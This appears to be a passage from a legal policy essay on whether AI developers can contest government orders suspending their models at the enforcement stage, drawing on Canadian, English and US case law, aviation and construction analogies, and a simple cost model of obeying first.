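The test can also favour the defendant, because it starts from a presumption that the legislature did not mean to deprive anyone of an adequate chance to contest an order. In *R. v. Hawkins Bros. Fisheries Ltd* (2006), the New Brunswick Court of Appeal let a defendant challenge a minister's order because nothing in the Aquaculture Act overcame that presumption. In *R. v. Klippert (Al) Ltd* (1998), however, the Supreme Court of Canada stopped a company from challenging a planning order it had not appealed. The same court later applied the test to a constitutional objection to parole conditions, according to Law360 Canada's *Charter challenge to Parole Board's post-release conditions was impermissible collateral attack*. The majority held that the offender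 should have challenged the conditions when the Parole Board made them, instead of breaching them first.

In England, the House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided two seemingly conflicting cases within about a year. Peter Wicks was rebuilding a storehouse when the local council served an enforcement notice on him for building without planning permission. He did not comply, and at his trial he wanted to argue that a councillor's bias and improper motives had influenced the decision. The Lords held that he could not, as Estates Gazette's *R v Wicks* reports. Planning law had its own detailed system of appeals, and the offence required only a notice that was formally valid and that no court or official had set aside.

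*Collateral challenge and enforcement notices* (1997) had already objected to the lower court's ruling in the same case, arguing that it would often force property developers into expensive High Court litigation to avoid a conviction, and that strict limits on that procedure could leave some without any remedy.

Peter Boddington smoked on a train to Brighton after the rail company had banned smoking in every carriage, and a magistrate fined him £10. He argued that a power to "regulate" smoking did not include a power to ban it completely. In *Boddington v. British Transport Police* (1998), the Lords held that he could raise this defence but had to prove it. He still lost because the Lords found the ban lawful, according to Tobacco Control Laws' summary of the case. Lord Irvine accepted that Parliament can limit such defences by statute.

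The difference between the two men's positions largely reconciles the decisions. Wicks had received a notice addressed to him, which he could challenge through a system of appeals, while Boddington had boarded a train with a sign addressed to all passengers. A safety order against one developer looks much more like Wicks's planning notice. If the statute behind the order provided a full appeal, an English court would probably follow *Wicks*, and the result would usually match Canada's.

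However, English judges may be harder to exclude with express words. Lord Irvine recalled a 1969 decision about a statute that forbade any court to question a commission's "determination". The House of Lords held that a determination based on a legal error was not a determination, so the ban did not protect it. That ban would have left nobody able to correct the commission, so a clause that barred challenges only at the enforcement stage and left a proper appeal open elsewhere would have a better chance of surviving.

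### Penalties after an agency's order falls

The distinction between civil and criminal contempt applies to orders made by judges. When a court sets aside an agency's order, the statute largely determines what happens to the penalties for disobeying it.

*Navel Orange Administrative Committee v. Exeter Orange Company Inc* (1983) is a partial guide to enforcing an order while its validity is being contested. California orange sellers refused to pay fees and file reports under a federal marketing scheme while they challenged it before the Secretary of Agriculture. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit made them comply in the meantime. The trial judge could consider only whether the scheme covered them and whether they had broken its rules. If their challenge succeeded, they could get back any fees they had not owed. A refund works well for fees, but it would not bring back the customers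 a developer lost while its model was off. The decision also does not settle whether a company that refused to pay, and later proved the scheme unlawful, would still owe a penalty for refusing.

The House of Lords came closer to answering that question. An earlier English decision reasoned that people must obey a byelaw with a procedural defect until a court sets it aside. On that view, a court could convict someone for an earlier breach even after another court had struck the byelaw down. Lord Nicholls said in *Wicks* that he was not persuaded. Lord Irvine went further in *Boddington*, saying it would be inconsistent with the rule of law for a court to convict someone under a byelaw that another court quashed the next day. Once a court finds a byelaw unlawful, he wrote, the law treats it as "never having had any legal effect at all".

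That principle does not settle every case, because a legislature can punish disobedience to any formally valid order still in force, as the FRONTIER Act seems to do. A statute that makes companies obey first should also state whether they owe penalties for a period in which the order turns out to have been unlawful, so that developers know this when deciding whether to comply.

### An order signed by the wrong official

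A hypothetical statute allows only a government minister to suspend an AI model and forbids the minister to delegate the power. The director of the ministry's testing laboratory, wrongly believing that she also has the power, signs an order suspending a model that can break into hospital networks. The statute gives the developer 15 days to appeal to an expert tribunal, which can cancel the order on any ground. Disobeying the order carries a fine, and the statute does not address defences at the enforcement stage. The developer's lawyers notice who signed the order but do not appeal. On day 20 the model is still running, and the government asks a court for an injunction and a fine.

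| Where the case arises | Would the judge consider the director's lack of power? | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota | Yes, because the statute does not forbid it | The developer wins |
| US federal court | Probably, for the same reason | The developer wins |
| Oregon | Probably not, because the developer could have appealed | The developer loses |
| Kansas | Probably not, because it is not among the listed defences | The developer loses |
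| Canada | Probably not, because the tribunal could have cancelled the order | The developer loses |
| England | Probably, because the defect is visible on the order | The developer wins |
| Any US court, after a judge has granted an injunction | Only if an exception applies | The developer is in contempt if it leaves the model on |

The Canadian result is the least certain. Deciding who may sign an order takes no knowledge of hacking, so the tribunal's expertise is a weaker reason than in *Maybrun* to leave the question to the tribunal. But the tribunal could have cancelled the order quickly, the statute aims to prevent harm, and the penalty is only a fine, all of which favour leaving the question there.

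In England, the result depends on whether the order looks valid. Lord Nicholls said it was well established that a defendant may object when an official's lack of power is apparent from reading the order alongside the Act. The director's signature is a defect of that kind. If a clerk had instead stamped the minister's name on the order without permission, the order would look valid and the developer would need evidence to show that it wasn't. A court that followed *Wicks* might refuse to hear that evidence.

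Small changes to the story would reverse some of these results. If the developer had appealed and the tribunal had wrongly decided that the director could sign, a federal court would probably not let the developer argue the point again. If the statute expressly barred challenges at the enforcement stage, the developer would probably lose in Minnesota and in federal court, unless the bar was unconstitutional. If the minister had signed the order and the developer's only complaint was about unrealistic passwords, a Canadian judge would almost certainly send that complaint to the tribunal. A federal judge might still hear a version of it, because under *McLaughlin* review in an enforcement case can include whether an order was arbitrary.

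Even if the developer wins, the minister can sign a new order that afternoon, and the developer will have to switch the model off. It will have gained only about three weeks of operation and freedom from the fine, while hospitals will have spent those weeks exposed to a danger that may have been real. A legislature could reduce the conflict by letting the enforcement judge consider validity only to check whether the person who signed the order held the office that the statute requires. That check takes minutes and needs no expert. The judge could then refuse to enforce an order from someone with no power to make it, and leave every other objection to the reviewer.

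## The argument for obeying first and contesting later

If a law stops developers from defending themselves by attacking an order, some of them will have to obey orders that are wrong. Under an obey-first rule, a developer must follow a safety order until a reviewer suspends it or sets it aside. The developer in the hospital case would have to switch its model off on Wednesday, even if a reviewer agreed a month later that the passwords were unrealistic. Congress has accepted that result for some cleanup orders at hazardous waste sites. The argument for accepting it with AI models has four premises:

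1. Leaving a dangerous model on can do more harm than switching a safe one off.
2. The issuer knows more about the danger than the enforcer does.
3. Hearing the merits again during enforcement rewards companies for disobeying.
4. If the order was a mistake, a reviewer can correct it.

Without some way of correcting mistakes, the rest of the argument would justify keeping a harmless model off for good.

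### Delay against a mistaken pause

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can take away a pilot's or airline's certificate immediately if it decides safety requires it. Pilots complained about this power at a congressional hearing (House Subcommittee on Aviation, *H.R. 1846*, 1998). Representative James Oberstar defended the FAA with the example of an airline crew who flew a Boeing 727 out of Fargo, North Dakota, after a night of drinking. He said he would rather hear from an occasional aggrieved pilot than explain to families why a plane had crashed. AI models can also do irreversible harm. If a model helps an amateur steal and publish a hospital's patient records while its developer contests a safety order, a later ruling that the order was right will not make the records private again.

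However, a company may also never recover what it loses during a pause. At the same hearing, Tom Wachendorfer, the president of the cargo airline Ameristar, said that an emergency revocation in 1995 had cost his company more than $3 million, none of which it had recovered. An AI developer could lose customers faster than an airline, because a business can often switch to a rival's model in a few days and may have no reason to come back.

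A pause may also prevent less harm than the issuer expects. If attackers can get the same help from another public model, switching this one off hurts its customers and does little to protect hospitals. The premise is therefore true of only some orders, depending on how much harm the pause prevents and how much it causes.

### What the issuer knows

A judge usually has less technical knowledge than the agency and less time to use it, but the agency knows more about a particular danger only if it has investigated it. *Emergency Revocation Orders of Air Carrier Certificates* (1991), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, examined 52 small airlines whose certificates the FAA revoked between 1987 and 1991. FAA inspectors had marked most earlier inspections as satisfactory at 28 of the 37 airlines with inspection records. In 19 of the 52 cases, a tip from an employee, competitor or customer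 prompted the investigation that uncovered the violations. An AI agency that acted on a tip without investigating would know little more than the judge, and the developer would probably know more than both.

Expertise also doesn't protect against an issuer with a hidden motive. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI*, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, said that a government kill switch for a communications technology would be "extraordinarily dangerous" if officials abused it. Suppose a Secretary suspends a popular chatbot the week before an election because its answers embarrass the president, but writes in the order that the chatbot helps hackers. A judge who must take the danger as given can't ask whether that was the real reason. A later reviewer might discover the real reason, but only after the election.

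Political misuse is the most serious objection to an obey-first rule, because the rule is most useful to a dishonest official when time is short. The National Transportation Safety Board, the separate agency that hears appeals from FAA orders, summarises a proposal that suggests a partial safeguard in its *Rules of Practice in Air Safety Proceedings* (2012). A law firm, MMO Legal Services, proposed that the FAA should have to swear that its investigation had revealed an imminent threat, and that the reviewing judge should presume the FAA's facts true unless the pilot rebutted them. A statute on AI could require a named official to swear to the test results. The enforcer could check for the sworn statement without judging the quality of the tests, and an official who invented a danger would risk prosecution for perjury.

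### Rewarding defiance

Suppose two developers receive the same order. One switches its model off and asks for review, which takes six weeks. The other refuses and keeps earning revenue, the government sues, and a judge hears the developer's expert the next day. The first developer loses six weeks of revenue waiting for a hearing that the second got quickly by refusing, so other developers would have a reason to refuse too.

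Large penalties might solve this without an obey-first rule, as Justice Kavanaugh suggested in the junk-fax case. According to Reason, the AI Kill Switch Act's maximum penalty for violating an emergency order is $20 million a day. A developer might make $5 million a day from its model and owe the full penalty only if it lost its case. It would then gain on average by refusing to obey only if its chance of winning were above 75%, so most developers with weak cases would obey.

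Relying on penalties alone has two problems. A developer that made more than $20 million a day would profit from refusing even if it was certain to lose. A developer that strongly believed in its product might also refuse and be wrong, and the hospitals would then suffer most of the harm. High penalties therefore make an obey-first rule less necessary but do not replace it, at least for the largest companies.

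### Correcting a mistake later

Ted Stewart, an American Airlines captain, told the House Subcommittee on Aviation that the FAA revoked all his certificates in May 1995 over aircraft ratings it thought he had received improperly. The Safety Board returned them in July. The FAA revoked them again in June 1996, partly over an allegation more than 17 years old, and the Board returned them again in August. Stewart said the Board called the second revocation an abuse of the FAA's power.

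An outside reviewer corrected both orders within eleven weeks, which somewhat supports the premise. But losing the first case did not stop the FAA from trying again, and Stewart said he had spent more than $100,000 on his defence. He kept his job only because his employer supported him.

Officials have little reason to admit a mistake, because the public will blame them if they lift an order and someone gets hurt, while the company bears the losses if the order stays. Wachendorfer described an example from Ameristar's hearing. After the FAA had presented its evidence, the judge privately told both sides' lawyers that there was no basis for the revocation. The FAA then threatened to appeal, which would have kept the airline grounded for longer, and Ameristar settled to get its certificate back. An AI developer that was losing customers every day would face the same pressure to settle. The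 chance to correct a mistaken order is therefore worth much more if the reviewer is independent of the issuer and can suspend the order during an appeal.

### A simple model of the costs

A short calculation shows how these considerations fit together. It is only an illustration, and none of the figures comes from a real order.

Let q be the probability that the order is right. Let H be the daily harm if a developer ignores a right order, after subtracting any good the model would have done that day. Let C be the daily cost if a developer obeys a wrong one, including losses to customers as well as to the company. Ignoring the order then costs qH a day on average, and obeying it costs (1 − q)C. Obeying first is better when:

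qH > (1 − q)C

Equivalently, the order is worth obeying when q, the probability that it is right, exceeds C/(H + C).

Suppose the hospital model, if the agency is right, has a one-in-100 chance each day of causing a $1 billion attack, so H is $10 million. In another case, an agency suspends a popular assistant based on a rumour. The daily chance of the same attack is one in 500, and millions of people rely on the assistant for their work.

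| | Hospital model | Popular assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that the order is right (q) | 80% | 30% |
| Daily harm if a right order is ignored (H) | $10 million | $2 million |
| Daily cost if a wrong order is obeyed (C) | $5 million | $20 million |
| Average daily loss from ignoring the order | $8 million | $0.6 million |
| Average daily loss from obeying it | $1 million | $14 million |
| Lowest q at which obeying is better | 33% | 91% |

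Obeying first is clearly better for the hospital model and clearly worse for the assistant. The developer's lost revenue is a poor measure of C, because if customers can move to an equally good rival overnight, the developer may lose millions while everyone else loses very little.

The risk of irreversible harm can change the result. H rises from $2 million to $52 million if we add a one-in-1,000 chance each day that the assistant, when the order is right, helps someone cause a disaster costing $50 billion. Ignoring the order then costs $15.6 million a day on average, compared with $14 million for obeying it, so the developer should obey even though the order is probably wrong. This reasoning is sound if the one-in-1,000 figure is, but an issuer could justify almost any order by making up a small chance of an enormous disaster. A legislature that relies on such reasoning should make the issuer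 produce evidence for both the probability and the size of the disaster.

If the daily figures stay the same, the length of the review doesn't affect the choice, because the costs of obeying and ignoring the order grow in proportion. But customers who would wait a few days for a model may not wait a month. Suppose that for the hospital model, C starts at $5 million and rises by $2 million each day as more customers leave for good. Over a ten-day review, obeying a possibly mistaken order costs $28 million on average and ignoring it costs $80 million. Over 45 days, about as long as a developer could wait for a court under the FRONTIER Act, obeying costs $441 million and ignoring costs $360 million. The two costs are equal at 36 days. From the nineteenth day, each extra day of obeying costs more than it saves, so a reviewer who could suspend the order by then would be valuable.

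An enforcer barred from examining the merits can't estimate q for a particular order. So the legislature has to decide in advance for a whole class of orders, and the most useful evidence is how often an issuer's past orders turned out to be wrong.

### Construction disputes in the United Kingdom

UK construction contracts have been subject to an obey-first rule since 1998. Either side can take a dispute to an adjudicator, who has 28 days to decide it unless the time is extended. The losing side must comply with the decision until a court or arbitrator finally decides the dispute or the parties agree otherwise. A contractor can therefore be paid within weeks, even if the dispute over the payment continues for years.

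Few adjudicated disputes seem to go on to court or arbitration. In *2024 Construction Adjudication in the United Kingdom*, Nazzini and Godhe (2024) surveyed 166 people who work in the field about the year to April 2024. Of the 164 who answered the question, 52% said none of their disputes had gone on, and another 18% said fewer than 5% had. Nazzini and Godhe recruited respondents through professional networks and social media, so the sample may not be typical.

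They also counted 219 reported judgments since October 2011 in which the specialist construction court ruled on whether to enforce an adjudicator's decision. The court enforced 77% in full, 3% in part and 20% not at all. The losing side most often escaped by showing that the adjudicator had no jurisdiction or had treated it unfairly. Most losers pay without contesting the decision and many cases settle before judgment, so the 23% not fully enforced is not an error rate for adjudicators. The figures also don't show how often adjudicators awarded the wrong amount. Some losers may have accepted a mistaken decision because another case would have cost too much.

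The construction record is good evidence that businesses will obey first if the rule is clear and courts support it, but it is weaker evidence for AI. In construction, a neutral adjudicator hears both sides before anyone has to pay, whereas an emergency order binds an AI developer before anyone neutral has looked at it. The construction court also considers jurisdiction and fairness during enforcement, which the FRONTIER Act would not allow a court to do when enforcing a final order.

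As with the orange sellers' fees, the largest difference is that lost weeks, unlike money, can't be repaid. English courts are careful even with money when repayment is in doubt. Nazzini and Godhe explain that an insolvent company seeking to enforce a decision against someone with a cross-claim has to provide clear security. A legislature could apply the same idea to AI by promising to compensate a developer for a wrongful order. That would protect the developer, but not the customers who had lost the service.

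### Emergency orders in aviation

The FAA's emergency orders are a closer comparison, because they take effect before any hearing and put people out of business. GAO's *Aviation Safety* (1998) followed 3,742 of them, in cases that the FAA closed between fiscal years 1990 and 1997:

| Outcome | Orders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate revoked | 1,691 | 45% |
| Certificate suspended | 1,209 | 32% |
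| FAA dropped the case | 170 | 5% |
| FAA's action reversed | 52 | 1% |
| Other or unknown | 620 | 17% |

The reversals and dropped cases together make up 5.9% of the orders, which probably understates the mistakes. Another 322 emergency revocations ended as suspensions, so the FAA may have been right about the violation but chosen too harsh a remedy. Some people in the last row got their certificates back by passing a new examination, and a few may have been competent all along.

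Stewart said the reversal rate was low because the FAA "wins by default", since a pilot who can't fly can't pay a lawyer. Oberstar took the same figure as a sign that the FAA was careful. Both could be true, and the cases that people fought to the end help separate the two explanations. AVweb's *Reviewing NTSB Appeals in 2002* found that pilots and other certificate holders won 15 of the 79 appeals it examined, or about one in five. Those appeals included ordinary cases as well as emergencies, and people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. Among the 52 small airlines in GAO's earlier study, the Safety Board overturned two revocations for lack of evidence and the FAA reduced three, together close to 10%.

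If 5.9% of orders are wrong, obeying first is better under the model unless C is more than about 16 times H. If one in five is wrong, the limit falls to about four times. Obeying first is better at either error rate for the hospital model, where C is only half of H. For the popular assistant, where C is ten times H, it is better only at the lower rate. An obey-first rule for aviation is therefore justified even if the numbers are quite uncertain, but one for AI might not be if the orders affected very widely used models.

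The record gives less support to the claim that the FAA's emergencies could not wait. GAO found that in half the cases, the FAA took more than four months after learning of a violation to issue the emergency order. Only 11% of orders came within a month. FAA officials replied that they often could not tell at first whether a case was an emergency. The pilots' association AOPA, in *Acting unethically?*, accuses the FAA of using emergency revocations to get round a rule against stale complaints after slow investigations. If the FAA could investigate for four months while a pilot kept flying, it could often have allowed a few more days for a hearing.

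Congress tried to provide a quick check in April 2000. A pilot now has two days to ask the Safety Board to decide whether there is really an emergency, and according to NTSB's *How to file Emergency Appeals*, the Board rules within five days. If it finds no emergency, the pilot can fly during the appeal. But the Board's rules required its judges to assume that the FAA's factual allegations were true. AVweb's *The “Hoover Dam”* reported that none of the first 24 petitions succeeded. Six failed on procedural grounds and a judge denied the other 18. When asked what circumstances could justify granting one, that judge said it would be hard to think of any.

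One of the 18 came from Baird, an airline dispatcher whose training records were incomplete. She had sent the FAA certified details of her training and heard nothing for five months, until an emergency order suspended her certificate. The judge called the FAA's silence "quite dismaying" but upheld the order, because he had to accept the agency's claim that she might be unqualified.

The NTSB defended its rule by arguing that it has to decide the whole appeal within 60 days, and that a five-day review should not become a trial of the facts. It also cited a successful petition in which a pilot, accused by the FAA of refusing a drug test, showed that he had passed one at the same place about three hours later. According to AOPA's *Final rule hones NTSB role in enforcement appeals*, the Board kept the assumption in 2012 but confirmed that judges may consider a pilot's evidence about the emergency.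 A five-day review is therefore possible, but it will catch few mistakes if the reviewer has to assume the issuer's claims are true.

There are several reasons not to apply the FAA's error rate directly to AI. The FAA was issuing more than 450 emergency orders a year, under long-established rules and usually after months of investigation. An AI agency would issue very few, about technology that changes quickly, and might have to act within days, as Commerce did in June 2026. Its orders could easily be wrong more often. Frontier developers can also afford lawyers, so fewer would give up a good case for lack of money, which would probably also raise the share of orders that reviewers overturned. When the FAA grounds a pilot, the airline can usually find another, but an order against a leading model could affect millions of users the same afternoon.

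### Supporters and critics in 2026

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) describes a power to slow or shut down any AI system that can cause catastrophic harm. Lieu argues that the power is urgent because AI is moving from answering questions to taking actions. In the model's terms, he is saying that H is large and growing.

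Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, supports the FRONTIER Act and calls it the most promising proposal so far for governing the risks of frontier AI. He likes that Commerce would leave most technical judgments to private verifiers and step in only when a catastrophe was imminent. That restraint should raise q, because an agency that acts rarely and on strong evidence will be wrong in a smaller share of its orders. Anthropic also supported a power to block unsafe models, even while it objected to the June order.

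One can support such a power and still reject a strict obey-first rule. Lieu's own bill would let a developer petition an appeals court on the first day and does not bar the developer from contesting the order during enforcement.

Thierer opposes the power itself. He told Reason that the government would be "very unlikely" to stop a cyberattack with it and far more likely to misuse it. He also expects companies to treat the legal minimum as good enough and stop competing to be safer. This second criticism applies more to the bill's permanent requirement to maintain a kill switch than to an emergency order, which a company receives only after something has gone wrong.

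Thierer also worries about foreign competition, since American law does not bind Chinese developers. If a Chinese model offers the same dangerous help, suspending an American one prevents less harm and costs more. This argument is much weaker if the danger comes from the American model's own behaviour, such as breaking into other companies' systems, because a Chinese rival doesn't make that behaviour any safer. He compares AI with commercial drones, where the United States required years of approvals and China came to dominate the market. But a suspension that an independent reviewer could lift within a week would do far less damage than years of approvals, so the comparison is a better argument against licensing AI models than against emergency orders.

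## The hearing and court review a developer must be offered

If the judge in the hospital case refuses to hear the network expert, the developer needs somewhere else to call that witness. Otherwise nobody outside the agency will check whether the passwords were realistic. This is also a constitutional matter in the United States, because the Fifth Amendment forbids the federal government to take property "without due process of law". That usually means notice and a hearing, and courts apply it to companies as well as people. Congress may move the hearing out of the enforcement case, but it can't simply abolish it.

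### Beef prices in wartime

The leading decision on moving the hearing dates from the Second World War. To hold down inflation, Congress let a Price Administrator set maximum prices nationwide, and on December 10, 1942 he set them for wholesale beef. Within eight days, several wholesalers in Massachusetts were knowingly charging more. At their trials they offered evidence that no wholesaler, however efficient, could sell at the legal prices without losing money. The judge refused to admit it, and juries convicted them.

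The wholesalers had offered their evidence in the wrong place. The price law gave a dealer 60 days to file a protest with the Administrator, but none of them had filed one. A dealer who lost a protest had 30 days to go to the Emergency Court of Appeals, a special court staffed by federal judges, and could then ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. No other court could consider whether a price regulation was valid.

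In *Yakus v. United States* (1944), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the convictions 6–3. Chief Justice Stone wrote that Congress may have one tribunal decide whether a regulation is valid and another decide whether someone violated it, as long as people get "an opportunity to be heard" and adequate judicial review. He thought this scheme could provide both. A dealer could challenge a price without first breaking the law. The Emergency Court could decide every legal question, including whether evidence supported the price, and dealers could ask it to admit evidence they could not reasonably have given the Administrator. The Administrator could also suspend a price during review.

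The scheme was still hard on dealers. The Emergency Court could not suspend a price temporarily, and its final rulings took effect only after 30 days, or later if someone went to the Supreme Court. Stone accepted this because judges may refuse temporary relief to protect the public, and he saw no reason Congress could not make the same choice in advance for every case. He reasoned that inflation would do irreparable harm, so the regulations had to stay in effect while dealers challenged them.

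A government lawyer defending an AI statute could use most of this argument, since a model that helps people break into hospitals may also do irreparable harm. But Stone had a second reason for using a separate court. Enforcement cases could arise in 85 district courts, which might have reached different conclusions about the same national price. The FRONTIER Act would send both the review case and the Attorney General's civil enforcement case to one court in Washington, so Congress would have to justify separating them by the need for speed rather than consistency.

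A suspension is also a heavier burden than a price limit, because a developer under a full suspension can't sell its model at any price. The wholesalers could have kept selling beef at the legal price, and the law did not force anyone to sell at a loss.

Stone did not decide whether a defendant could object to a regulation that was unconstitutional on its face, or whether the government could convict someone who was still "diligently seeking" a ruling through the proper procedure. A developer could easily end up in a civil version of the second situation if it sued on the day it received a final order, left the model on, and faced an enforcement case before the reviewing judge had ruled.

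### Justice Rutledge's dissent

Justice Rutledge, joined by Justice Murphy, agreed that Congress could create a single court for challenges to the price law and deny all temporary relief. But he objected to the law's instructions to the ordinary courts. In his view, Congress may keep a kind of case away from a court altogether, but it can't tell a court to enforce a rule and also to ignore the Constitution.

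Rutledge gave the example of a regulation that set a higher maximum price for merchants of one race or religion than for others. Under the majority's rule, a judge would have to convict a merchant in the disfavoured group who missed the protest deadline and charged the higher price. Rutledge doubted that the Supreme Court would ever uphold such a conviction, so he thought the majority had stated its rule too broadly.

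He also objected to splitting a criminal trial in two. The Administrator could decide part of the case on written evidence, and the jury would never hear about what might be the most important issue. He warned that Congress could do the same for almost any crime.

Rutledge thought that civil cases raised partly different considerations, noting that the government could keep prices in force through injunctions and contempt while a challenge continued. This distinction is useful for safety orders because an injunction switches the model off and ends the immediate danger. If prosecutors later charge an executive with disobeying the order, letting her expert testify will lengthen the trial but won't put any hospital at risk. Congress could therefore bar the defence that the order is invalid when the government seeks an injunction and expressly allow it in a prosecution. The FRONTIER Act leaves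 unclear whether a defendant can raise it in a prosecution.

### Fines that make review too risky

A right to go to court has little value if people are too afraid to use it. In *Ex parte Young* (1908), a dispute over Minnesota's limits on railway rates, a railway could test the law only by breaking it and risking enormous penalties. The Supreme Court held that penalties heavy enough to frighten people away from the courts have the same effect as a ban on going to court.

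A legislature can avoid this problem by letting people challenge an order while they obey it, as the price law did. It can also make them wait to challenge the order until the government sues, as long as they do not owe heavy fines for refusing to obey on reasonable grounds. The Superfund law, which governs hazardous waste cleanup in the United States, takes the second approach.

Under that law, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) can order a company to clean up a site that may present "an imminent and substantial endangerment" to health or the environment. The company can do the work and then ask for its money back, or refuse and wait for the EPA to sue. It can't challenge the order in court before then. General Electric, which had received at least 68 of these orders, argued that companies had no real choice. A company that refused risked fines of $37,500 a day for up to six years,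 and punitive damages of up to three times the cleanup costs if the EPA did the work itself.

In *General Electric Company v. Lisa Perez Jackson*, Judge Tatel (2010) rejected this argument for the federal appeals court in Washington. He reasoned that a company that refuses an order pays nothing until the EPA sues, and that a judge then decides, without deferring to the EPA, whether the company is responsible for the waste. The company owes fines only if the order was proper and the company refused willfully and "without sufficient cause". Even then, the judge may decide not to impose them.

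General Electric's supporters also pointed out how rarely companies refused. The company's own expert had found 75 refusals among the 1,638 most recent recipients of orders, or 4.6%. The trial judge thought this was enough to show that companies could refuse, and Tatel added that the others may have complied because they thought the orders were right. The refusal rate doesn't establish whether they did, because some companies may have thought their orders were wrong and obeyed anyway. The opinion does not give the number of such companies.

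Finally, General Electric argued that an order harms a company as soon as the EPA issues it, by lowering its share price, damaging its brand and making it more expensive to borrow. The court held that the Constitution does not protect a company from these losses, because they come from the market's reaction and the order takes away no legal right. An AI developer that complained about its share price would face the same difficulty. But a suspension also forbids the developer to run or sell its own model. The developer could argue that this directly restricts its property, and the ruling in *General Electric* would not defeat that argument.

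The Supreme Court declined to hear the company's appeal in June 2011, according to SCOTUSblog's *General Electric Co. v. Jackson*. Tatel's ruling therefore binds the trial court that would hear civil cases under the FRONTIER Act. The ruling helps the government less than it first seems to, because Tatel answered *Young* by saying that a company could contest the order when the EPA sued. The FRONTIER Act would remove that opportunity for final orders.

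The government would have to rely on *Yakus* instead and argue that a developer can sue while it obeys. That argument is good for final orders. But a developer under a provisional order can't bring an ordinary challenge while it obeys, and if it refuses, the bill provides no defence for reasonable grounds. The fines are also much larger than Superfund's. Six years of daily Superfund fines at the 2010 rate would come to about $82 million, and the FRONTIER Act's maximum fines would exceed that on the ninth day.

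### The Sacketts' lot in Idaho

Less than a year after it declined to hear General Electric's case, the Supreme Court ruled for the recipients of a different EPA order. Mike and Chantell Sackett had filled part of a small lot in Idaho with dirt and rock to build a house. The EPA decided that the lot contained protected wetlands, ordered them to restore it, and refused their request for a hearing. By the government's account, they risked penalties of up to $75,000 for each day they did not comply.

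In *Sackett v. EPA* (2012), all nine justices agreed that the Sacketts could challenge the EPA's order in court at once. The EPA had issued the order under the Clean Water Act, which, unlike the Superfund law, has no clause banning early challenges. The Sacketts could therefore use the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets people challenge final agency action if they have no other adequate remedy. The justices did not decide whether the Constitution would have required the same result.

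The two cases suggest that a court will usually hear a challenge early if the statute doesn't say otherwise, but that Congress can delay the challenge if it says so clearly and gives the recipient a fair hearing later. The FRONTIER Act clearly delays it by declaring that a provisional order is not "final agency action", so a developer could not rely on the basis for review that the Sacketts used. The developer would have to argue that the Constitution itself requires earlier review, a question *Sackett* did not settle.

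### Challenges to the agency's structure

A company may argue that an official should not be hearing its case at all. In *Axon Enterprise v. FTC* (2023), the Federal Trade Commission had challenged Axon, the maker of Taser stun guns, over its purchase of a rival. Axon argued that the Commission's structure was unconstitutional, partly because the president could not easily remove the administrative judge who would hear the case. The law allowed companies to challenge the Commission's orders in an appeals court after they were issued, but the Supreme Court let Axon bring its structural claim in a trial court immediately, because winning later could not undo the harm of going through an illegitimate proceeding.

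The FRONTIER Act preserves claims of this type, but they would probably help a developer little. The president can dismiss the Secretary of Commerce at any time, so Axon's complaint about removal would not apply to a case the Secretary decides personally. A developer could object that the Secretary issues the order and then rules on it, but American courts have generally allowed agencies to combine these roles. A court could also rule on that objection without deciding whether the model was dangerous.

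### Who decides a fine

The Seventh Amendment preserves the right to a jury in many civil cases, including some in which the government seeks a penalty. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission could not impose penalties for securities fraud in its own proceedings. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026), the Court reasoned that civil penalties are meant to punish, and that courts with juries historically imposed such punishment. The Court recognises an exception for "public rights" matters, such as immigration and tax collection, but it warned judges to apply it with care. Justice Sotomayor, dissenting, said the ruling could threaten more than 200 statutes that let agencies impose penalties.

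The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ordered AT&T to pay about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. Both companies paid and then argued that they should have had a jury. In June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled against them 8–1 in *FCC v. AT&T, Inc*.

Chief Justice Roberts explained that the FCC's orders had not obliged the companies to pay. A company could ignore such an order without owing interest or a further penalty. To collect the money, the government would have to sue and prove its case to a jury, and the FCC's findings would carry no weight at that trial. Justice Thomas agreed about the jury but dissented. He would have returned the companies' money because they had paid in the good-faith belief that they had to.

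A safety order can't work like an FCC fine, because an order that a developer may ignore would not shut anything down. The ruling still matters for penalties for disobeying an order. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Attorney General would have to sue for a penalty, and the developer could ask for a jury to decide whether it had broken the order. The jury could not decide whether the model was dangerous, because the Secretary would already have settled that in a final order.

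A developer would argue that this makes an official's finding conclusive, which Roberts said the FCC's findings were not. The Attorney General would answer that the penalty is for disobeying the order, so the jury doesn't need to find that the danger existed. *Yakus* supports the Attorney General, since the juries in that case decided only whether the wholesalers had willfully broken the price regulation. The Attorney General's argument is probably stronger, though *Yakus* came 80 years before *Jarkesy* and depended on the wholesalers' chance to have the regulation reviewed elsewhere. An injunction is safer than a penalty, because courts have historically granted injunctions without juries.

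The AI Kill Switch Act is more open to a jury-trial challenge, because it would let the Secretary of Homeland Security set a penalty after a hearing within the department. If the Secretary could collect the money without first proving the case to a jury, a developer could argue that the penalty is like the one in *Jarkesy*. The government would then have to show that an AI safety case falls within the public rights exception. Congress could avoid the dispute by having the Secretary propose a penalty and requiring the government to prove its case in court before collecting it.

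### Six safeguards

The price law and the later cases suggest which protections a developer should get elsewhere if it can't contest an order during enforcement. The Constitution may not require all of them in every case. The table compares them with section 8 of the FRONTIER Act, as the U.S. House of Representatives published it in July.

| Safeguard | What the FRONTIER Act provides | How well it does |
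|---|---|---|
| Notice | A warning and a chance to respond before the order, unless the danger is too imminent | Well |
| Reasons | A preliminary basis at first, then full written findings | Well |
| Access to the evidence | Everything the Secretary relied on, but only in the expedited hearing | Partly |
| A deadline for review | 30 days for the Secretary to decide the hearing, but no deadline for the court's decision | Partly |
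| A possible stay | None from a court for a provisional order, and one for a final order only if the court finds it unlawful | Poorly |
| Automatic expiry | 45 days at most for a provisional order and 90 for a final one, with unlimited renewals | Mostly well |

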